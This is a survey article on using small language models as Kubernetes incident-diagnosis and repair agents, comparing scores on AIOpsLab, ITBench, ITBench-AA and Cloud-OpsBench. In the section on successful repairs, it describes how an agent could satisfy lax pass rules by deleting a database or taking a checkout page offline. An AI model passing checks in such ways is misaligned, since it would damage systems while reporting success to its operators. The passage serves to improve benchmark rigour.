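# Small language models as site-reliability and incident-diagnosis agents

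## Incident response, its stages, and what counts as a small model

Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping a computer system available to its users. When something breaks, an engineer on call reads the system's records, works out which part failed and why, and then restarts, reconfigures or reverts that part. Researchers now give this job to language models equipped with tools, known as site-reliability agents. AIOpsLab and ITBench were the first tests of such agents on live clusters of machines. Many of the best-known results come from large proprietary models, which run only on servers their makers control. Those results don't show how much of the job a small model can do on a single graphics processor (GPU) that the operator owns.

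### One incident from alarm to recovery

A hypothetical online shop has four services: a frontend that serves the web pages and, behind it, checkout, payment and shipping. Each is a separate program, and they call one another over the network, a design known as microservices. At 14:00 a programmer releases a new version of payment with one wrong setting. It now listens for requests on port 8081, while checkout still sends them to port 8080. Payment is running but receives no requests.

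Detection happens five minutes later, when the share of failed page requests at the frontend passes a preset limit and sets off an alarm. The alarm concerns the frontend, where customers' requests enter, and contains no information about payment. Localization means naming the component where the fault began, which here is payment. Root-cause analysis adds that the 14:00 release caused the fault by changing the port. The repair, which some benchmarks call mitigation, could be a corrected setting or a rollback to the previous version. The last stage is checking that customers can pay again, because a repair command can finish without an error and still not fix the fault.

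Researchers use "root-cause analysis" more loosely than this. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, score an agent only on the component it names, which is localization. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, ask for up to three elements: the component, the type of fault and the time it began. They count an answer as correct only if every requested element is right. An agent's score on the first kind of test therefore does little to predict its score on the second. Some repairs also don't need the full diagnosis. In the shop, an operator who knows only that payment is at fault and that it changed at 14:00 can roll it back.

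### What Kubernetes does without a language model

Most of the test systems run on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and nearly every study uses its terms. Kubernetes' *Glossary* defines a node as one worker machine and a pod as the smallest object in the system, a set of running containers. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. A deployment manages identical copies of a pod, called replicas. A Kubernetes service gives those replicas one network address, so callers don't need to know which pod answers. Settings can be stored in the deployment itself or in a separate object called a ConfigMap, which holds them as name-value pairs.

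Network policies control which pods may connect to each other. By default, all connections are allowed. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that once a policy applies to a pod in a given direction, the pod accepts or makes only the connections that some policy allows, with a few exceptions such as traffic from the pod's own node. A policy that omits a legitimate caller therefore blocks it, even though every pod keeps running. In Kubernetes 1.36, the policy interface also cannot log blocked connections, so an investigator has to infer the cause from failures on the caller's side.

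Kubernetes repairs many failures by itself. Its documentation on self-healing lists the main responses: it restarts a failed container according to a preset policy, replaces a failed pod in a deployment to keep the number of replicas constant, and removes a failed pod behind a service from the list of addresses that receive traffic.

A program can also hang without crashing. To detect this, operators define health probes, small checks that Kubernetes repeats every ten seconds by default. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds. Kubernetes restarts a container when its liveness probe fails. If a readiness probe fails, the container keeps running but its pod stops receiving traffic. A startup probe delays the other two until a slow program has finished loading. By default, Kubernetes acts on a liveness or readiness probe after three failures in a row. According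 to the same page, badly configured liveness probes can spread a failure. Under heavy load, healthy containers answer late, Kubernetes restarts them, and the remaining pods receive even more work.

Almost none of this helps the shop, because the payment containers have not crashed and all the replicas exist. The shop's engineers never wrote a readiness probe. Kubernetes counts a missing probe as a success, so it treated each new pod as healthy and continued the release. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a release with four replicas and default settings keeps between three and five pods at any moment while it replaces old pods with new ones. The shop's release replaced all the old pods, and payment stopped working.

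With a readiness probe on port 8080, the first new pods would have failed the check, Kubernetes would have stopped replacing old pods, and at least three old pods would have kept taking payments. A person or another program would still have had to roll back the release, because Kubernetes only marks a stalled release as having exceeded its deadline. Rolling back takes a single command, and Kubernetes keeps ten old revisions by default.

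That command has two limits that matter for any agent using it. First, it restores only the pod template, the part of the deployment that describes the pods. If the wrong port number had come from a ConfigMap, or a faulty network policy had cut off checkout, customers would have met much the same errors and the rollback would have changed nothing. Second, the documentation suggests checking the number of ready replicas afterwards, but in the shop that number would be four out of four both during the outage and after the repair. Only a test payment or the error rate at the frontend can show whether the repair worked.

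The faults that remain for an agent or a person are mostly those in which the software runs as instructed but the instructions are wrong. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Kubernetes can restart containers, but someone must address the underlying application issues separately. Some of these faults are suited to a runbook, a fixed procedure for a known kind of incident. The rule "If errors rise within ten minutes of a release, roll the release back" would have fixed the shop's problem without any diagnosis.

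### Telemetry, and why symptoms appear in the wrong place

An investigator works from telemetry, the records that a running system emits. Bi and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as processor use, request counts and error rates.
- Logs are lines of text with a time stamp, which programs write as they run.
- Traces follow single requests. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such data, defines a trace as the path of a request through an application; each call along the path leaves a record, or span, with its duration and status.
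- Events are Kubernetes' own records of what it did, such as restarts, evictions and failures to place a pod on a node.

Lee and colleagues count only logs, traces and metrics, leaving out events. This matters in the shop example because the events show Kubernetes replacing the payment service's pods at 14:00, which points straight to the release. The checkout logs show hundreds of refused connections to payment on port 8080. The traces end in an error at the call from checkout to payment, with no span from payment itself. The metrics show error rates climbing at the frontend and checkout, while payment's request count drops to zero and its processor use falls.

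The faulty service may show few errors itself, because a fault spreads from a service to the services that call it. If payment does not answer, checkout cannot finish the order, and the frontend returns an error page. An investigator who picks the component with the most errors therefore picks a service affected by the fault rather than its source. Lee and colleagues show the pattern in a test system called Market, where a slow Shipping service also makes Checkout and Frontend slow. In a case from Bi and colleagues, a cart service could not reach an inventory service, and customers saw cart errors on the frontend. The decisive log message, a refused connection to inventory, appeared 609 times during the incident, but it had also appeared 43 times in the preceding period, which was considered normal. An error message is weak evidence unless the investigator knows how often it appears in normal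 operation.

The volume of telemetry makes all of this harder. Each of the 90 cases that Bi and colleagues assembled contains between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows. No language model can read millions of rows at once, so either a program selects the evidence beforehand or the model has to search for it.

### The agent and its harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot query a database or restart a pod. The program around it, which researchers call the harness, does that. The harness feeds the model data, carries out the model's requests and controls when the run stops.

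In the most common arrangement, the harness first sends the model a description of the incident and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it accepts. One tool might query the metrics database, and another might fetch the logs of a given pod. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back, because the model retains nothing between calls. For the shop, the model might first list error rates by service, then fetch the logs of checkout, then look up what changed around 14:00. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the harness reaches its limit. An agent that only diagnoses needs only read-only tools, but one that repairs must also have permission to change the system, so a wrong guess can cause another outage.

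Harnesses differ in how much they leave to the model. Bi and colleagues used three. In the first, a program puts the changed metrics, log patterns and other evidence into a single prompt, and the model answers once, without tools. In the second, the model writes database queries in a loop, with up to 100 calls per case. The third is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the model writes and runs its own scripts for up to an hour. Other research groups write the steps of the investigation into the program and have the model fill in parts of them. The same model can score very differently in two of these harnesses, so a test score reflects the model and harness together.

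The design also affects how large a model is needed. In a long loop, the model must make dozens of well-formed requests in a row and follow a transcript that grows with each one. A single call requires neither, but its result depends entirely on what the selecting program put into the prompt.

### Size classes and memory

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights learned during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A small model is an open-weight model of up to about 35 billion parameters that can run on one GPU. The boundary is a convention, and Lee and colleagues set it at 20 billion.

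The number of parameters fixes how much memory the weights take up. Divide by eight to turn bits into bytes:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Operators often compress them to 8 or 4 bits through quantization, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. At 4 bits each, the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model need 2 GB (4 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte).

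| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |
| 117 billion | 234 GB | 117 GB | 58.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, and many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB. A 31-billion-parameter model fits on the consumer card at 4 bits but needs the data-centre GPU at 16 bits. A trillion-parameter model fits on neither at any of these precisions. All these figures are for the weights alone. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the transcript, so an agent reading many logs needs far more of it than a chatbot answering short questions.

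Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which complicates the parameter count. Such a model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The number of active parameters governs its speed, but its memory use depends on the total, because any sub-network may be needed for the next token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, of which roughly 5 billion are active for each token. OpenAI released it at about 4 bits per weight, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU. It is small by the one-GPU test, but it has more than three times the 35 billion parameters of the size limit. It is best treated as a borderline model, because a good result from it shows what one expensive GPU can do but not what a 4-billion or 30-billion model can do. Larger open models, such as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, need several GPUs.

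Low-priced proprietary models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are poor stand-ins for small models. Their makers do not disclose their sizes, and price depends on hardware, efficiency and commercial strategy as well as the number of parameters. Operators also cannot download them. The comparison by Bi and colleagues therefore includes no model that counts as small. Four of its six models are proprietary, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, are large open models. Lee and colleagues tested small models, from 4 billion parameters upward, alongside two frontier models, which were among the most capable available at the time.

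Lee and colleagues cite cost and confidentiality as the reasons operators want small models. The bill for a proprietary model grows with the number of incidents, and in their test a frontier model cost roughly 70 to 210 times as much per incident as a small one. But they ran the small models through Amazon's cloud service and paid by use. A GPU that an operator buys costs the same however many incidents there are, so the saving depends on that number. Confidentiality matters because logs and traces can contain customer identifiers, internal addresses and details of how a system is built, and some organizations are not allowed to send them to an outside company. A large open model on the organization's own servers would also keep this data in-house, but the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would fill seven 80 GB GPUs at 4 bits.

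## AIOpsLab and ITBench: the first tests on live clusters

AIOpsLab and ITBench appeared in January and February 2025. Each gives an agent a running Kubernetes cluster with an injected fault and lets it change the cluster as well as read from it. Microsoft Research and university partners built AIOpsLab, and its published results include no small model. Researchers from IBM and the University of Illinois built ITBench and tested two open 8-billion-parameter models alongside GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's frontier models at the time.

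In *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025) first considered replaying recorded incidents, which would have been simpler than breaking a live system. They dropped the idea partly because companies keep their incident data private and partly because an agent has so many possible actions. A recording shows only what happened at the time, not what would have followed if the agent had restarted a different service.

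### How AIOpsLab runs a problem

Each test case, which Chen and colleagues call a problem, combines a task, a workload, a fault and an expected solution. A central program, the orchestrator, takes the agent through it:

1. It deploys a demonstration application, either a social network or a hotel-booking site, made up of many microservices.
2. A workload generator sends simulated user requests, so that the telemetry resembles that of a site in use.
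3. A fault generator breaks something.
4. The agent receives a description of the problem and works through a small set of functions, which fetch logs, metrics and traces or run shell commands.
5. The agent submits its answer, and an evaluator compares it with the expected solution. For a repair, the evaluator inspects the cluster instead.

The faults are either symptomatic or functional. Symptomatic faults, such as lost network packets or a failed pod, imitate a symptom and have no deeper cause to find, so they appear only in the detection and localization problems. Functional faults have a cause in the application or in the Kubernetes layer beneath it, such as a wrong port number in the social network, much like the fault in the online shop.

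Each problem has one of four tasks: detection, localization, root-cause analysis or mitigation. For detection, the agent only answers yes or no. For root-cause analysis, it gives two labels, the layer of the system where the cause lies and the type of fault. For the shop, the correct labels would be the Kubernetes layer and a misconfiguration, and an agent could give both without knowing that the 14:00 release had changed the port.

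### What the AIOpsLab agents scored

Chen and colleagues ran four agents on 48 problems: 13 each for detection and localization, and 11 each for root-cause analysis and mitigation. Two of the agents were plain loops in which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4-turbo issued shell commands. The third used ReAct, a pattern in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The fourth was Flash, a workflow agent designed for recurring incidents. The results in *AIOpsLab* do not specify which model the ReAct and Flash agents used.

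| Agent | Detection | Localization | Root-cause analysis | Mitigation | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo with shell | 23% | 31% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-4-turbo with shell | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% | 49% |
| ReAct | 77% | 69% | 45% | 36% | 56% |
| Flash | 100% | 62% | 36% | 55% | 59% |

The last column is out of 59 answers because each root-cause problem has two parts. In the localization column, an agent gets credit if the true component is among its first three guesses.

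There are so few problems that a single mitigation problem is worth nine percentage points, and Flash's lead over ReAct in mitigation comes from two repairs. The gap between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, which both ran in the same plain loop, is much larger. GPT-3.5-turbo repaired nothing and still took more than twice as many steps per problem, about 15 compared with 6. This shows how much the model mattered in this harness, but not how much size mattered, because OpenAI has disclosed neither model's size.

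Flash's perfect detection score is also hard to interpret, because all 13 detection problems contained a fault. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues ran two extra problems with no fault. Only GPT-4-turbo with a shell recognized both as healthy, while the other three agents, including Flash, raised false alarms. Two problems are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but false alarms matter because an agent with permission to make repairs may respond to one by changing a system that works.

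### ITBench and its agent

ITBench covers site reliability, security compliance and cloud cost control. Its 42 reliability scenarios are built from 21 distinct faults, each presented once with request traces and once without. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in *ITBench* that only about 20% of applications have tracing enabled, so the version without traces is more common in practice.

The researchers examined 105 incidents in IBM's online products and rebuilt some of their patterns with open-source software. The applications include a demonstration shop, a hotel-booking site and two data stores. The faults include corrupt container images, memory leaks, network delays, tampered requests between services and a network policy that blocks a port.

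ITBench doesn't test detection, because monitoring software raises the alert. The benchmark program checks that the application works, injects the fault, confirms that the expected alert has fired and only then lets the agent start. A typical alert reports a high error rate on the checkout service.

Jha and colleagues built their own system of two agents that run in a fixed order, and ran it with four models. The diagnosis agent reads the active alerts, gathers logs, metrics and traces from the affected service and its neighbours, and writes a structured report naming the faulty component. The mitigation agent reads that report, draws up a plan, changes the cluster and checks the alerts again. It also has a tool that makes it wait before checking, because an alert can vanish for a moment on a live system.

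Both agents ask a tool in plain English to, for example, list the pods, and a language model inside the tool writes the command. A checking program sends the command back for correction if it finds errors. Another model call summarizes long outputs so that the main model doesn't have to read raw logs, but the extra steps add places where a run can fail. In one scenario, GPT-4o's request for traces failed a format check. After many more attempts, the run ended with two written repair plans and the alert still firing.

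The design makes the small models' scores harder to interpret. The four models under comparison did the planning, but Jha and colleagues also list separate models for code-focused work, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A much larger model may therefore have written the commands for an 8-billion-parameter planner. If so, the planner's score overstates how well a system built only from small models would perform.

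### Scores by model

In ITBench, a diagnosis passes if the component the agent names as the root cause exactly matches the true one. This tests localization rather than full root-cause analysis, because ITBench had no automatic way to grade the agent's explanation of what was wrong with the component. A repair passes if the alert clears.

The measure for both is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a scenario, the general formula for k attempts is

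pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For one attempt this reduces to c ÷ n. The researchers planned ten runs of each scenario for each model, 420 in all, and averaged the results over the scenarios. A separate partial score from 0 to 1 gives some credit for naming a component close to the faulty one in the map of the system.

| Model | Class | Diagnosis | Repair | Partial score for root cause |
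|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Frontier model in 2024 | 13.81% | 11.43% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large open model | 3.10% | 3.33% | 0.16 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Small model | 3.57% | 0.24% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small model | 0.99% | 1.98% | 0.07 |

GPT-4o diagnosed about four times as many incidents as the better small model. Granite's lead over the 70-billion-parameter Llama is within the margin of error, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. On this evidence, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters did little for diagnosis. The ranking is clearer for repair, but the counts are tiny. Granite's 0.24% is one success in 420 runs.

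Llama 3.1 8B also had the shortest average times, at 58 seconds to a diagnosis and 245 seconds to a repair, compared with 72 and 282 for GPT-4o. But the averages include only successful runs, and Llama 3.1 8B had about four successful diagnoses.

Difficulty accounts for much of the spread. Jha and colleagues graded each scenario with a formula:

complexity = ∛(length of the fault's path × repair steps × technologies involved)

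A corrupt image that affects three components in turn, takes one step to fix and involves two programming technologies scores ∛(3 × 1 × 2), or about 1.8. A memory leak that affects eight components, takes six steps to fix and involves three technologies scores ∛(8 × 6 × 3), or about 5.2. On the easy scenarios, GPT-4o diagnosed the fault in 36% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 10%, Granite in 8% and Llama 3.1 8B in about 1%. On the hard ones, GPT-4o diagnosed 5%, Granite 1% and the two Llama models none. No model repaired a hard scenario in any run.

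The stronger models did much better with traces. GPT-4o's diagnosis rate was 18.10% with them and 9.52% without, and its repair rate without them was 2.86%, which implies about 20% with them. Llama 3.3 70B's diagnosis rate fell from 5.24% with traces to 0.95% without. Granite scored 3.33% with traces, slightly below its overall 3.57%, so it gained nothing measurable from them. Granite had only about 15 successes in total, so this may be chance, but it would also fit a model that could not use the traces.

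Repeated runs of the same scenario often ended differently, even though the researchers had set the models to be as predictable as possible. GPT-4o diagnosed the fault in scenario 21 in eight of ten runs and repaired it in five. Jha and colleagues attribute this to small changes in live telemetry, such as a processor reading of 58% in one run and 71% in the next, which are enough to alter the model's output and redirect the investigation. Operators would see the same variation in production, where an agent gets only one first attempt at each incident.

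### Why ITBench has two headline figures

The February 2025 preprint has 94 scenarios, and according to its abstract, agents resolve 13.8% of the reliability scenarios. The version that Jha and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July has 102 scenarios and a figure of 11.4%. The lower figure doesn't seem to mean that the test became harder or that the agents did worse.

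The 13.8% is GPT-4o's diagnosis rate, the share of runs in which the agent named the right component, whether or not it fixed anything, so "resolve" is the wrong word for it. The 11.4% is almost certainly the repair rate from the same experiment, because the preprint already reports a repair rate of 11.43% and the conference slides for *ITBench* label 11.4% as failure mitigation over 42 reliability scenarios. The slides also list 50 compliance scenarios, as the preprint does, which leaves ten for cost control, up from two. All eight added scenarios are therefore outside site reliability.

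The preprint's main text also misreports 13.81% as GPT-4o's diagnosis score with traces, which has probably added to the confusion. The appendix shows that this figure is the average of the scores with and without traces.

The relevant ITBench figure for an agent that must repair faults is 11.4%. The corresponding figures for the small models tested are 0.24% and 1.98%.

### How far the 2025 scores still apply

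These scores come from 2024 models. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, and AIOpsLab's two named models are older. None of the four models in ITBench was trained for this work. The results are good evidence that small models of that generation could hardly do the job in that harness, but weak evidence about a small model released in 2026.

Scores from AIOpsLab and ITBench aren't directly comparable. GPT-4-turbo's 49% in AIOpsLab includes detection, which ITBench leaves out, and the two benchmarks use different faults and harnesses. On repair alone, GPT-4-turbo scored 27% in AIOpsLab, while the newer GPT-4o scored 11% in ITBench. Jha and colleagues argue that differences in realism explain why published success rates vary so widely. This is plausible, but neither study ran the same agent on both benchmarks.

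Both benchmarks have since changed or found new uses. AIOpsLab had grown to 100 problems by the time Chen and colleagues presented it in 2025, so later overall scores may not refer to the original 48. *RIVA* (2026) uses it to compare a new harness with the ReAct agent, and *AOI* (2026) is part of a line of work that turns failed diagnostic runs into training signals. In ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in May, agents inspect a recorded snapshot, so its scores are not a continuation of ITBench's results on live clusters.

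### What counts as a successful repair

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares the two benchmarks' pass rules. In AIOpsLab, a repair passes if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench, it passes if the alert has cleared. Both rules are easy to check without a human or model as judge, but both accept some repairs that an engineer would reject.

In ITBench's scenario 15, something was corrupting the requests that the checkout service sent to the email service. Llama 3.3 70B found high error rates on both services and checked their settings. It concluded that the email service was short of memory, noticed that it had only one replica, and added a second. The alert cleared and the repair passed, although the diagnosis was wrong and the agent had done nothing about the corruption. Perhaps the fault affected only the original replica, so the new one could respond properly.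 If so, the service would have stayed healthy only as long as the new replica did.

Jha and colleagues found real incidents in which engineers also restored service without ever learning the cause. Customers who can order again have little reason to object, but the score doesn't distinguish a sound temporary fix from a lucky one.

The results table suggests that this was not an isolated case. Llama 3.1 8B repaired about twice as many runs as it diagnosed, so at least half of its successful repairs came without a correct diagnosis. A runbook that added a replica to whichever service raised the alert might have passed some of the same runs without a language model. The reverse also occurred, as GPT-4o diagnosed scenario 13 in most of the runs with traces, but no model ever repaired it.

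Each rule could fail more seriously in the online shop example. Kubernetes counted the shop's payment pods as ready throughout the outage, so if "up" means that every pod is running and ready, the shop satisfies AIOpsLab's rule before an agent does anything. An agent could also satisfy that rule by deleting the payment database and starting an empty one. It could satisfy ITBench's rule by taking the checkout page offline. With no orders to fail, the error rate would drop and the alert would clear, but customers still could not buy anything.

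Fu and colleagues found that neither benchmark checks for damage elsewhere in the system or whether a repair lasts through a wait or a restart. Their test adds both checks and sends new traffic after the agent has finished. The best of their ten configurations of recent frontier models passed 64.3% of attempts. That figure comes from different applications and far newer models, so it can't show how many of the 2025 repairs would have passed the stricter test.

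## Naming the root cause from recorded incidents

On a live cluster, telemetry differs from run to run, so an agent's score depends partly on luck, as Jha and colleagues found with ITBench. Recorded incidents remove this variation because researchers break a real system once, save its telemetry and settings, and show every agent the same evidence. However, an agent working from a recording cannot act on its diagnosis, for example by restarting a pod, or test a guess by changing a setting. This limitation is partly why Chen and colleagues built AIOpsLab on live systems.

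ITBench-AA and Cloud-OpsBench are both built on recorded incidents and include results for small models alongside much larger ones. Gemma 4 31B was the only small model among ITBench-AA's reported launch scores. Cloud-OpsBench has results for three small models, with 8, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

### Two ways to replay an incident

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for replaying recorded incidents. An injected fault can vary in severity between live runs because its effect depends on how busy the system is, where Kubernetes places the pods and which requests are waiting for a retry. If two agents score differently in separate runs, the difference may come from the agents or from the fault. Repeating the runs gives a more reliable average for each agent, but the agents still never face exactly the same incident.

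Live runs are also slow. Each time an agent works on a fault, the test program has to reset the cluster, start the simulated traffic, inject the fault, confirm that it took effect and clean up afterwards. With a recording, researchers go through these steps only once per fault.

ITBench-AA and Cloud-OpsBench give the agent access to the recording in different ways. In ITBench-AA, the agent gets a folder of files and a command line, and can search everything at once. OpenRCA, an earlier benchmark, also lets agents run code over saved files. In Cloud-OpsBench, the agent calls tools like those it would use on a real cluster, and a program looks up the saved reply to each call, so the agent never sees the files.

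Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fault in TrainTicket, a demonstration ticket-booking system, in which a database stops accepting writes and payments fail. An agent with all the files could search them for rejected writes and find the cause without knowing how the services fit together. An agent with only tools starts from a report of failed payments. It has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the results and then request that service's logs. On-call engineers work roughly this way, so Cloud-OpsBench tests more of their job.

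### A network policy in ITBench-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, launched the ITBench-AA benchmark with IBM in May 2026. The benchmark has 59 site-reliability tasks, of which 40 are public and 19 are held back so that developers cannot train on them. Each task provides a snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, with alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and a map of the application. Every model runs in Stirrup, the company's open-source harness, with up to 100 turns per task and three attempts at each.

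In one of the public tasks, customers' requests are failing at the frontend of a demonstration application. A successful run goes like this:

1. The agent reads the alerts, which show when the incident took place.
2. It searches the traces and logs for that period and finds that the failures concern traffic to the frontend.
3. It uses the map of the application to work out which services are affected.
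4. It reads the Kubernetes configuration files and finds a network policy that blocks the frontend.
5. It submits one entity, a network policy named "frontend-block-all-ports".

The fourth step is the hard one to think of, because blocked connections leave no log entry and the agent has to suspect a policy before it looks for one. Once it looks, the policy's name reveals the cause. If an engineer had written the policy by mistake, its name would probably not reveal the problem, and the agent would have to compare the policy's rules with the traffic the frontend needs.

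### The scoring rule

An agent in ITBench-AA submits a list of the entities it holds responsible. Artificial Analysis compares the list with IBM's answer key by a rule called average precision at full recall:

score = correct entities ÷ all submitted entities, if the list contains every true cause
score = 0, if any true cause is missing

Suppose an incident has two true causes, A and B. The answer "A, B" scores 1. The answer "A, B, C, D" scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, because half of the list is wrong. The answer "A" is correct but incomplete, so it scores 0. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also describes using a language model to help match submitted names to the answer key, so an agent can still get credit for a name with an unusual spelling.

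The rule penalizes a missing cause more than an extra one. If an agent assigns probability 1 to A being a cause and probability q to B also being one, submitting A alone has an expected score of 1 − q. Submitting both has an expected score of q + 0.5(1 − q), which is higher whenever q is more than one third. When there is only one cause, the expected score is the average probability of the listed suspects, so adding a less likely suspect lowers it.

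The rule also means that a model scoring 37% may have named the cause in more than 37% of runs. Suppose every incident has a single cause. A model that names only that cause in 37% of runs and misses it in the rest scores 37%. So does a model that names it in 74% of runs but always adds one healthy component. An engineer would much prefer the second model, since two components are quick to check. The second model is riskier in an unattended system that acts on every component named, because the system would change a healthy component each time.

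Some of the entities marked wrong are present only because of the test. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a model loses points if it names the true cause but also names the controller of Chaos Mesh, the software that injected the fault. The model is right in one sense, because the controller did break the system. Real outages have no such controller, so a model that loses points this way might do somewhat better in production than its score suggests.

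### Launch scores and costs

| Model | Class | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Frontier model | 47% | $5.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | Large open model | 40% | $1.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Proprietary | 40% | $1.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Small model | 37% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Frontier model | 30% | $2.23 |

GPT-5.5 came close to the leader with 46%. The proprietary Qwen3.7 Max scored 42%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, scored 38%. Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight model, came within one point of DeepSeek and ten points of the leader, at about one thirty-eighth of the leader's cost. In the original ITBench, the 8-billion-parameter models scored far below GPT-4o, but the task and scoring rule were different, so the two gaps are hard to compare.

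The $0.14 is the price of using Gemma through a hosted service, not of running it on an operator's own GPU. Gemma also took an average of 58 turns per task, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5. ITBench-AA's cost figures don't include the extra GPU memory that such a long transcript needs.

Long investigations were not associated with high scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used 83 turns per task, more than Gemma, but scored lower. Artificial Analysis found that models that investigated for too long tended to add symptoms and fault-injection software to their lists of root causes.

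### How much of a gap could be chance

With only 59 tasks, a different selection of incidents could have changed these scores noticeably. If each task counted as simply right or wrong, a score near 40% would have this standard error:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 59) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points

This error is an upper limit, because partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones and each model attempted every task three times. If the three attempts were as informative as three different tasks, n would be 177 and the error would be 3.7 points. The true error lies between 3.7 points and the upper limit, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

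The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If the errors are independent, two standard errors of 6.4 points combine to √(6.4² + 6.4²), or about 9 points. The ten-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma is slightly more than one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Gemma's three-point deficit to GLM-5.1 can't be distinguished from chance on these figures.

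But the models all attempted the same 59 tasks, so they can be compared task by task. Hard incidents lower both models' scores, so part of the error cancels out in this comparison. If the correlation between the two models' results across tasks were 0.7, the standard error of the difference would fall from 9 points to about 5, and a ten-point gap would be fairly good evidence that Claude was better. The actual correlation can't be calculated from the averages alone.

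### The leaderboard since the launch

As of late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns, 12.9 per task, but was not among the top three. The best score is 19 points above Gemma's launch score, just over two standard errors on the cautious estimate, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Some of the rise since May could come from newer models having been trained on the 40 public tasks, which count toward the headline score along with the private tasks.

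The same leaderboard lists Gemma as having the lowest cost per task, at $0.00. Running a 31-billion-parameter model can't cost nothing, so a provider was probably offering it free, or the price was missing. The $0.14 figure from the launch is more useful.

Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer small model, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. It matched GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that a newer small model would beat Gemma's 37%, because the Index does not currently include ITBench-AA.

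### How Cloud-OpsBench records its cases

The first version of Cloud-OpsBench had 452 cases. The later version has 754, covering 57 types of fault. The cases run on two demonstration applications: OnlineBoutique, a shop with 11 microservices, and TrainTicket, with 41. The faults include mistyped image names, full disk quotas, failed node components and bugs in the code.

Wang and colleagues used language models to generate the cases. One agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a plan for injecting a fault. A second reset the cluster, confirmed that it was healthy and carried out the plan. A third checked that the fault was active and had the expected symptoms. The check is necessary because Kubernetes may repair the damage before anyone records it, for example by moving a pod to a healthy node. The researchers discarded 46 of the 800 plans because they never produced stable or diagnosable symptoms.

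For each remaining case, a program ran all 12 diagnostic tools on every relevant object in the cluster and saved the replies. A TrainTicket case contains about 1,700 saved replies on average. The agent gets only a description of the symptom, such as failing payments, and may make up to 20 tool calls. It then names the faulty component and the type of fault, and both must be right.

### Results by model size

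The table gives results from the 754-case version for ten models. All ran in the same ReAct harness with extended thinking turned off by default, which may have lowered the scores of models that rely on it. The last column shows the share of tool calls in OnlineBoutique that repeated an earlier call.

| Model | Class | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Large open model | 76% | 63% | 0% |
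| Qwen3.5-27B | Small model | 70% | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Frontier model in 2025 | 68% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier model in 2025 | 67% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Low-priced proprietary model | 65% | 53% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Proprietary | 64% | 64% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Frontier model in 2025 | 52% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Small model | 41% | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Large open model | 40% | 21% | 1% |
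| Qwen3-8B | Small model | 19% | 22% | 46% |

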